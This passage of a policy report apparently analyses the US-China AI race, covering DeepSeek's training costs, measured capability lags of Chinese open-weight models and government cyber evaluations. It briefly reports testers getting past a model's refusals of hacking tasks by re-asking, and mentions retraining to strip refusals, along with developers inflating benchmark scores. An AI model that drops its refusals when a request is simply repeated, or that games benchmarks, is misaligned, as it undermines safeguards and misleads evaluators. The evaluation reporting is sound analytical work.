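| R1 weights | Performance and visible reasoning | OpenAI has reasoning models to itself |
| R1 paper | The method, by trying it | Reasoning models need masses of human-written solutions |
| Distilled models | Performance on cheap hardware | Good reasoning needs a very large model |

The first, third and fifth rows concern capability questions that outsiders could settle by running the models. The R1 paper mostly transferred technology, although it also corrected a belief. None of the five items included DeepSeek's chip count, the cost of its failed experiments or its plans.

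### The $5.6 million

The famous $5.576 million figure comes from the V3 report, where DeepSeek multiplied 2,788,000 hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main training took 2,664,000 of those hours, teaching the model to handle long documents took 119,000, and final adjustments took 5,000. The chip was the H800, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that the American company Nvidia could sell to China until Washington banned the sales in October 2023.

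The report warns that this figure covers only the official training run, excluding "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component to find out how much it mattered.) The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the machines, and it is for V3, not R1. In a later version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek reported that R1 took another 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000, again leaving out trial runs, this time on a smaller model.

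The GPU hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently checks them using a standard rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter and published formulas for training compute. For a model of V3's size, the formulas predict 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported, though this does not prove the reported figure is true. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, accepts the $6 million figure for the sake of argument but notes that outsiders can verify the size of the model and not the number of tokens.

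Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, published his essay on 29 January (Willison, 2025), mainly to defend American controls on chip exports. He also disputed the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. That idea compares the cost of one training run with a company's total spending. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He cited news reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had some 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, and he guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American laboratories had. At the implied price of $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 would cost about $41 million.

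Amodei then argued that V3 was "on trend". He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year, and he thought V3 was worse than the year-old American models by about a factor of two. An on-trend V3 should therefore have cost 4 × 2 = 8 times less than those models. Eight times $5.6 million is $45 million, which fits "a few $10M's". If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, the ratio is only 5.4, and DeepSeek was slightly behind the trend. He concluded that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older and cost much less, but that the difference was nowhere near the ratios people were quoting.

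The same calculation gives a different result for DeepSeek and Meta. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.8 million GPU hours with the 30.8 million that Meta used, on better chips, to train the largest Llama 3.1, which performed comparably or worse. Llama 3.1 came out five months before V3. At a fourfold fall per year, the hours should have fallen by a factor of about 1.8 in that time, but they fell by a factor of eleven.

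Both comparisons can be right, because Meta's training costs were public while Anthropic's and OpenAI's were secret. Anyone who judged American efficiency by the published American models would have found V3 astonishing. Only people inside the closed laboratories could tell that V3 was about what they expected, and outsiders could not check Amodei's claim that it was. American secrecy thus contributed to the overestimate of DeepSeek. Amodei forecast that American companies would soon reach the same costs, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million GPU hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss of August 2025, although that model is smaller than V3 and OpenAI used better chips.

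In October 2025 Fortune (2025) was still repeating the misreading, explaining the sell-off in American technology shares by saying that investors had realised R1 cost "a fraction" of what frontier American models did. That is true of the training run, but Fortune named the wrong model and left out all the costs that DeepSeek had warned its figure excluded.

### Ten days in January

V3 and its cost figure had been public for a month before most people reacted. Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and said Anthropic had noticed it in December. The public noticed when the free DeepSeek app, which included R1, reached the top of Apple's App Store (NBC DFW, 2025). Amodei suspected that people were fascinated to see a model's reasoning for the first time.

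On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. The investors who sold were revising their estimate of how many chips the world would need, not of how far China lagged. Amodei called the fall baffling, since in his experience companies spend the savings from cheaper training on better models.

The same day, President Donald Trump told Republican members of Congress in Florida that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry and that cheaper methods were a good thing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive for its price and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released the reasoning model o3-mini four days later, but it had said in December that it expected to do so around the end of January, so the release is poor evidence that R1 sped up OpenAI's plans.

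On 29 January Amodei and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, disagreed about US export controls on chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding China up, because scarcity pushes Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei replied to this kind of argument that DeepSeek had plenty of chips and that the controls were not the main reason for its ingenuity. DeepSeek's chief executive had said in a 2024 interview, quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, that the problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. His remark suggests that the controls hurt DeepSeek, which supports Amodei's view, but a company hurt by scarcity can also learn to economise.

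Amodei had argued for tighter export controls on chips a few weeks before R1, and afterwards called them "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He reasoned that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027. If China could get them, there would be two AI powers, and if it could not, there might be one with a lasting lead. R1 could hardly have changed his mind, because he would have taken a weak DeepSeek model as evidence that the controls worked, and he took a strong one as evidence that the rival was serious. He did say that large-scale smuggling would refute his argument, since he thought a billion dollars' worth of smuggled chips could be hidden but a hundred billion could not.

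Just Security reports that Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill at the end of January to ban imports of AI models from China and exports of them to China, including open models. Congress had been considering limits on American open releases since McCaul's bill the year before, so the push for restrictions predated R1. Hawley's bill went further by also covering imports.

Few people are on record as having changed an estimate of China's lag. Schmidt gave one figure before R1's release and a different one after, though Qwen and the R1 preview had already convinced him. Trump and Hawley are not known to have given any figure beforehand. Amodei gave a figure of seven to ten months, but he had made no earlier public estimate to compare it with, and he presented it as what he had expected. Later assessments did change. In April 2025 Stanford University's annual AI report found Chinese models near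 parity on two important tests, after double-digit gaps a year before, according to Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025). JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* later described R1 as a "forcing event" that revealed a far narrower gap.

### Copying the method

R1 was itself a reproduction. Amodei writes that it essentially replicated o1 about four months after OpenAI's preview, without access to OpenAI's weights or method. Just Security adds that DeepSeek used o1 for inspiration and training. DeepSeek says that V3 learned from ordinary web pages and books, that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not deliberately add synthetic text from OpenAI in the last phase of this training. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs. o1 hid its reasoning, so nobody could simply have copied it, whatever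 V3 picked up from the web. Knowing that reasoning models worked probably mattered more, and OpenAI revealed this when it announced o1.

Others reproduced R1's effect on a small scale within days. On 24 January Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, announced that his team had applied the R1-Zero method to a number puzzle, using a model with 3 billion parameters. The model learned to check its own attempts, and the computing cost less than $30. In March a group from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, both Chinese, reported 50 per cent on the 2024 AIME with a 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek had reached 47 per cent when it applied the R1-Zero method to a model of that size, and the group used about half as many training steps. Like the Berkeley team, the group started from Alibaba's open Qwen weights.

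Neither result matched the full R1, which had a far stronger base model. Amodei expected this, because he thought reasoning training was at an early, cheap stage where several companies could get good results if they had a strong pretrained model. He also thought this stage would soon end. A few months later, the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning for three weeks on 512 H800 chips, which *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts at about 258,000 chip-hours and $530,000. DeepSeek had used 147,000 chip-hours for R1 on the same number of chips. MiniMax may have drawn on R1's paper, but it had its own base model, and its costs alone don't show how much it borrowed.

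The transfer was quick, and it helped students and companies that had less to start from more than it helped the leading American laboratories. Amodei expected American laboratories to use only the DeepSeek efficiency methods they hadn't already found.

### Better estimates, more alarm

The argument that openness calms rivals assumes that they fear the worst about each other, but the Americans had underestimated Chinese capability. Testing the models made their estimates more accurate, as the argument predicts, but the new estimates frightened them, as Sputnik had frightened an earlier generation. The opposing argument therefore fits V3 and R1 better, at least on the question of alarm.

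The documents made it possible to quickly correct the overestimate that followed. DeepSeek listed what its $5.6 million excluded on the same page as the figure, so Amodei could use the company's own numbers to rebut the legend within ten days of R1's release. Had DeepSeek announced only the figure, nobody outside the company could have said what it left out. But investors and journalists had already formed their view, and most did not go back to the table in the paper. Evidence about capability spread accurately because anyone could try the app, while the evidence about cost was in a technical paper that needed careful reading.

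A second misreading concerned openness. In 2026, the R Street Institute wrote that R1 and its successors had led policymakers to see openness as the way adversaries advance at low cost. R1 is weak evidence for that view, because DeepSeek trained its own base model and the only American weights involved in the release were the Llama models that two of the six distilled models were built on. If anything, R1 showed how much a Chinese developer could do without American weights.

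It is harder to say whether the alarm made anyone race faster. The biggest American investment plan of that month, the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, became public on 21 January, a day after R1 and well before the panic, so it cannot have been a response to the panic. According to Fortune, Anjney Midha, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, told a conference in October 2025 that the open-source ecosystem had "accelerated the race geopolitically" and called the result discouraging for the United States and its allies. He was describing a trend rather than a decision that R1 caused. None of the sources discussed here documents a laboratory skipping a safety test because of DeepSeek, which is the outcome the race models give reason to fear.

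### If DeepSeek had stayed closed

If DeepSeek had offered R1 only as an online service and kept the weights private, most of the public shock would probably still have happened, because it came from the app. V3's weights had been free to download for a month without causing a sell-off. Independent testers could also have measured R1's performance through the service.

If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed but made the same claim of a cheap training run, there would have been more room for disbelief and for wilder guesses. The operator of an online service can hide the size of its model or pass questions on to someone else's. Because DeepSeek released R1's weights, nobody could claim that the model was a front for ChatGPT or that it needed a secret warehouse of chips for each answer, and American government testers could later examine DeepSeek's models on their own computers. Without the weights,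 some American officials might have gone on thinking China was two years behind, while others might have feared a breakthrough they couldn't inspect.

If DeepSeek had kept R1 secret, Americans would have underestimated China for longer, though perhaps not by much. JPMorganChase's account of the contest suggests that some event is usually needed to reveal the true state of affairs. But Alibaba's open Qwen models had already led Schmidt to stop underestimating China, and they would have kept improving. The underestimate could have persisted only if several Chinese companies had stayed silent, but in 2024 they were competing with one another for users and engineers.

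A case where the observer had overestimated its rival would test the calming argument more fairly. If American officials had believed in early 2025 that China was already ahead, R1 might have reassured them a little, since it was about level with o1 on the tests that DeepSeek published, beating it on some and trailing it on others. But it could have reassured them only if they believed R1 was DeepSeek's best model, and the V3 report had shown a month earlier that the company did not always publish its strongest model first.

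## 2025 and 2026: estimating a rival's capability from its released models

Eight months after DeepSeek released R1, the American government published test results for DeepSeek's models. British government testers followed, and several independent researchers regularly update their own comparisons. By the summer of 2026, most of their estimates put the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, about four to eight months behind the best closed American models on sale. These estimates are much more precise than the "couple of years" that American officials used to quote, but they cover only models that Chinese developers chose to publish.

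### From a download to a date

An analyst can turn published weights into an estimate in four steps:

1. *Run the model.* The analyst downloads the weights, installs them on her own computers with the developer's recommended settings, and checks the installation by reproducing one of the developer's published scores.
2. *Draw out its best performance.* Testers call this elicitation. It means trying different prompts, giving the model tools such as a command line, and letting it work long enough to finish.
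3. *Score it on held-out tasks.* These are tasks that the test's owner keeps private, so that no developer can train a model on them.
4. *Find the date.* The analyst looks up when a closed model first reached the same score. The time between that date and the open release is the lag.

The last step is easy to try with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and these are the index scores needed to date it.

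| Model | Access | Release date | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 13 November 2025 | 149.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open weights | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score above 151.60, came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6, a lag of five months. The gap in points also implies a lag of about five months. On 20 April the best closed model on sale, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.13 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. The top score on the index rises about 14 to 15 points a year, and at 14.5 points a year that gap would take 0.42 years to close.

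The agreement is partly luck. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 150, the matching model would have been GPT-5 and the lag would have been more than eight months, because no company raised the top score by much between August and November 2025. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28. The bottom of that range also matches GPT-5, and the top is above the score of any closed model on sale that day. The range probably exaggerates the uncertainty about the lag, since an error in estimating a test's difficulty would shift the scores of Kimi K2.6 and its American competitors together. Even so, the estimated lag for one model could easily be wrong by two or three months.

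The scores also change as Epoch AI adds results. Gemini 3 Pro was two points above GPT-5.2 in an earlier edition of the table, which had data up to December 2025, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the later edition.

Averages over several models are steadier. Epoch AI first estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by three months, or about 7 points. For the period since January 2026, it estimates four months and 8 points, a slight widening since October 2025 according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At the usual rate of 14 to 15 points a year, an 8-point gain would take more than six months. Epoch's estimated lag is shorter because closed models improved unusually fast that winter. The top score rose from about 150 in early November to 157.73 in early March, nearly 8 points in less than four months.

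### What the government testers found

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST published CAISI's first large set of results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, on 30 September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark, by the widest margin in software engineering and cyber, where it solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

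CAISI did not convert those results into months. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind", but that was true only in some subjects. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent and V3.1 scored 40.0. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, they scored 86.9 and 79.3. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, it judged the model the best from China to date, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1 on Cybench but narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics competition problems.

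By the time CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it had a way to calculate a lag. It borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates these scores from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five subjects equally, and scales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

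The benchmarks DeepSeek chose made V4 Pro look about as good as American models only two months older. But in its technical paper, DeepSeek wrote that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it comparable overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, released that February.

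*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, covers only cyber skills. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to eight that usually need ten years' experience in security. It also ran each model ten times through The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and almost seven months older on the simulated attack. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

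The table compares the estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. One figure comes from outside government. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the dating procedure to an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Basis of the estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro: lag in months | GLM-5.2: lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own benchmark claims | about 2 | 2 or less, for coding |
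| DeepSeek's written statement | 3 to 6 | |
| Artificial Analysis index | | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | over 7 | just under 7 |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | | about 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 | about 6 |

UK AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month lag is a little generous to V4 Pro. In the simulated attack, V4 Pro got less far than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

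### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of test. Estimates under four months use public benchmarks or benchmarks the developer selected. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that outsiders cannot obtain, on which Chinese models do worse. SPAR (2026), a research programme, finds that the measured gap between the two countries varies almost fivefold depending on the metric.

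The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by four months on its general index, but by about seven on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues against using a single number because it hides which capabilities open models have matched. A security service concerned about long cyberattacks should give more weight to the seven-month gap than to the four-month one.

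The estimates also cover different groups. Epoch's seven-month average for Chinese models goes back to 2023, when China had few strong models, while its four-month figure is for open models from any country in 2026, so the two don't conflict. The trends are harder to reconcile, because Epoch found the general gap slightly wider in 2026 and UK AISI found the cyber gap narrower. Epoch's gap grew only from three months to four, which one model's release date could easily account for, so the widening may not be real. UK AISI found a larger change, but it is based on only two recent models.

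A lag can be measured only for capability levels that an open model has reached. GLM-5.2's four-month lag is the age of the closed model it equalled, not of the best closed model. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump in cyber skill that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The first evidence on that came in July with Moonshot's Kimi K3. In the joint tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so on about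 20 of the 41. The assessment gives no lag in months. Three months after the April jump, the best Chinese open-weight model had not matched it, so the lag for that level was still growing.

By then, American estimates had come close to the measurements. In June 2026 David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. His estimate is near CAISI's figures and longer than the cyber figures.

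### What can go wrong in a test

*Benchmark tuning* makes a model look better than it is. A developer can train on problems very like those in a public test, on purpose or because the problems have spread across the web. SPAR finds that laboratories report scores 5 percentage points higher on average than independent testers get, with no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent to GPT-5.5's 81.0 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but only 41.7 to 78.0 on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. Some of that difference may come from PortBench's tasks being harder and longer rather than from tuning. But V4 Pro was also far behind on a private set of abstract puzzles, by 46 per cent to 79. Something similar may have happened with Kimi K3, which came out a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6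 Sol with public scores that seemed to match it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 argues that it had not caught up.

If a Chinese developer distilled its model from an American one, the score still measures what the Chinese model can do, but an analyst would be wrong to use it to judge how fast the developer could advance without the American model. A model trained on another model's answers may also fail to learn skills those answers don't show, such as how to recover from the fourth failed attempt at an attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on exploits, but this is a guess, since limited experience with long tasks would have the same effect.

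Circumstantial evidence suggests that something makes up for Chinese companies' smaller supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Yet Z.ai's next models stayed within months of Anthropic's. Distillation may explain this, as may hiring good engineers and reading published research. An American official who believes the cause is mostly distillation will expect the lag to grow if American companies protect their services better, while one who credits the engineers will not.

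*Weak elicitation* makes a model look worse than it is. CAISI used a short prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, which tells GLM-5.2 to explain its answer and state its confidence. Without the prompt, its scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower. UK AISI says it made no special effort to optimise the open models and so probably underestimates them slightly. V4 Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Neither institute retrained the models to remove refusals or improve a particular skill, which a military user would have good reason to do. A fair test of what a hostile state could get out of the weights would take months of such retraining.

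Different testing tools can raise or lower a model's score. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, its software for running the model and its limits on how much text the model may process. Official assessments have also reported different scores for the same model on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of 8 July and 24 per cent in the joint assessment two weeks later. Neither document explains the difference. Some comparisons between models are less sensitive to the test setup. When UK AISI let models process 20 times as much text on the short tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

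*Chips* limit how widely a model's capabilities can be used. CAISI ran the Chinese models on advanced Nvidia chips in the cloud, so its scores show what one copy of V4 Pro can do on good hardware, but not how many copies China could run at once. UK AISI put the cost of one run through its simulated attack at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro, using the developers' list prices. At those prices, an attacker could run V4 Pro about seventy times for the cost of one Opus run. But running many copies also takes enough chips, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Commey notes that with a model as demanding as Kimi K3, a release gives effective access only to people with the computers to run it. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, even UK AISI and CAISI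 could run only a small selection of cyber tests.

### A minimum without a maximum

Even a test without these errors would measure only the published model. The developer's best model is at least that capable, but worst-case planners care about the most capable it could be.

An analyst might believe only that China's best model scores between 145 and 160 on Epoch's index, with every value equally likely. When Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, her range narrows to 151.6–160 and its midpoint rises from 152.5 to 155.8. If she plans for the worst case, she still plans for 160, but if she plans for the average, she is now more worried. Unless she learns something about what the company is holding back, a released model's score can only raise her estimate or leave it unchanged.

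She can lower the top of the range only if she knows how much developers usually hold back. If she is confident that no Chinese developer withholds a model for more than three months, their unreleased models are at most three months of progress, or about 3.6 points, ahead of their released ones. The top of the range then falls from 160 to about 155. Because this lower estimate depends entirely on the three-month limit, the record of what developers have held back matters as much as the scores.

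American companies have held back a good deal of capability. Epoch's table dates o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025. OpenAI had shown the model publicly almost four months before anyone could buy access to it, a delay as long as the average lag of open-weight models in 2026. On 5 August 2025 the company published the weights of gpt-oss, which scores 140.79 on the index, and two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150.00. A Chinese analyst who judged OpenAI by gpt-oss would have underestimated it by seven or eight months of progress, but could have avoided much of this error by looking at o3, which was already on sale and scored 147.27.

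Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites it as a model that a developer kept from the public because of its hacking ability. CAISI tested it with the company's outer safeguards switched off. It scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8, both publicly available. China's lag in writing exploits was longer than any published figure when measured against Mythos Preview instead of the models on sale. Epoch also lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased and gives it no score.

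The Chinese record is thinner. The report on DeepSeek's V3 mentioned the R1 series less than a month before R1 came out. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow within eleven days. Alibaba sells some of its Qwen models only as a service, but outsiders can still test them. Qwen3-Max, a closed model from September 2025, scores 144.94 on Epoch's index, slightly below an open Qwen model from July. Qwen 3.6 Plus, also closed, beat the best open Chinese model by less than a point when it appeared in March 2026, and Kimi K2.6 overtook it three weeks later. The closed models that Chinese companies sold were therefore not much better than the open ones.

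A rival may also have models that no outsider has used. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it is "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good", and he called it arrogant to assume otherwise. He offered no evidence of such a model, but a well-kept secret would leave none, so he may still be right. The Air Force made the same argument about Soviet missiles in 1960.

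The missile analysts eventually found an upper limit by looking for what a large programme could not hide, such as construction workers and launch sites. The equivalent for AI is chips. Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. If he is right, a secret Chinese model far ahead of the published ones would need hardware that China doesn't have. But chips give only a loose upper limit. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of its rough estimate for GPT-5, yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Analysts can use chip counts to rule out a Chinese model trained on a hundred times more computing power, but not one that uses the same chips better.

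David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current safety tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

### When a regular publisher goes quiet

A developer that publishes regularly also gives its rivals evidence when it stops. Articles on nuclear fission had appeared often until American physicists stopped publishing on the subject. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed this and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

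Invented numbers show how the inference works. Suppose analysts see a 10 per cent chance that a laboratory is hiding a much stronger model. If it is, they think there is a 60 per cent chance it would publish nothing for six months. If it isn't, they put the chance of six silent months at 20 per cent, because training runs fail and chips arrive late. After six months of silence, the chance of a hidden model is

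(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25.

For a laboratory that seldom publishes, six quiet months are likely either way, with probabilities of perhaps 95 and 90 per cent. The same calculation then gives 10.5 per cent, close to the starting estimate. Regular publishing therefore reassures rivals only while it continues, and a company that stops may cause more alarm than one that never published.

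A company's decision not to release a model usually has more than one possible explanation. Alibaba may keep its best Qwen models closed because it wants to charge for them. A company could also withhold a model because its government told it to or because the model was disappointing. An analyst who has tested the company's earlier releases can judge how strong the next one ought to be, but if it isn't released, she can't tell from outside whether it was too weak or too valuable to publish.

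### Who can inspect whom

Nearly all the tests of a rival's models described here are American tests of Chinese models. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from the public site Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, where the developers could not observe the tests. When it tested the American models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it could use versions unavailable to ordinary customers, without the outer safeguards that block dangerous requests.

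Chinese analysts have much less to work with. They can download American open-weight models, but judging by gpt-oss, these are much less capable than the models the same companies sell. The best models are available only as services, which can be hard to reach from China, as DeepSeek's engineers found with o1. A determined state can buy access through intermediaries, which Commey counts among the ways a rival obtains a substitute, but it gets only the version with safeguards. Mythos Preview was not on general sale.

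Chinese releases therefore help Washington correct its estimates of China, while Beijing learns little about the United States in return. If anyone is now making worst-case assumptions about a rival's best AI for lack of evidence, it is more likely to be Chinese planners than American ones. More Chinese openness would not help them, because they need evidence about American models. The United States would have to publish more, and the game-theory models of openness imply that the leader has the least reason to do so.

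Chinese laboratories get some evidence from the American government's publications. CAISI reported Mythos Preview's scores beside those of GLM-5.2, including scores on ExploitBench, a public test. A Chinese laboratory can run ExploitBench on an unreleased model and compare the result with Mythos Preview's 57.2 per cent. But it has to trust CAISI for that figure, and it may doubt the agency's impartiality. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the agency's first results with the words "American AI dominates".

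## Summer 2026 onward: reactions in Washington and Beijing to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese open-weight models changed the debate in Washington in the summer of 2026. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. American and British testers measured both within weeks, but by then officials were arguing mostly about how Moonshot had built its model and whether to let Americans use it. The Trump administration considered blocking Chinese models, backed away, and in November restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing praised open models in July and in October proposed export licences for the strongest ones.

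### GLM-5.2

American estimates of the U.S. lead had shrunk before GLM-5.2 came out. David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months the same month the model was released, so GLM-5.2 did not contradict him as R1 had contradicted Gina Raimondo and Eric Schmidt. Still, Axios reported that GLM-5.2 "rocked the internet" over its first weekend by matching models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on long autonomous tasks. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that users called it the first Chinese open-weight model reliable enough for daily programming.

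CAISI published less flattering results on 8 July. It found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and well below Opus 4.8 at writing browser exploits. Writing exploits is only one kind of long task, so the two verdicts don't strictly conflict. But anyone who concluded from the first weekend that China had caught up could learn within three weeks that it was still behind.

A better estimate did not address what worried Americans most. The leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. According to Axios, much of the debate concerned "the risk of being surprised tomorrow", and testing a published model gives little warning of future surprises. Americans also had trouble assessing progress on their own side. One security researcher told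 Axios that he used the best American models to follow how skills such as finding software flaws were developing, and he feared that limiting access to them would make it harder for defenders to anticipate what was coming.

The day after GLM-5.2's release, news broke that the administration was holding off on adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. A panel from several departments had approved the additions in 2025, but the administration delayed them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who saw "a positive signal" for steadier relations, in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting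 DeepSeek* (2026). The delay began before GLM-5.2's release, so the model did not cause it. Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025 and still released GLM-5.2.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on the eve of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5, at the top of a widely watched ranking for front-end coding (programming what users see on a website). The Wire China (2026) called this a first for a Chinese model. Kimi K3 cost about half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington. American and South Korean chip shares fell sharply, as Nvidia's had after R1.

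The joint British and American assessment came out about a week after the announcement. Kimi K3 had led the coding ranking but was far behind the best American models in the two governments' cyber tests. Washington had the cyber results the same week officials began accusing Moonshot of theft.

The testers had used Moonshot's online service because the company did not publish the weights until 27 July. Most of the evidence about Kimi K3's capability, and most of the alarm, therefore came before anyone outside the company could download the model. Publishing the weights let American engineers test it for longer and without the company watching, and gave them a strong model to build on. This technology transfer came eleven days after the evidence.

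### The distillation accusation

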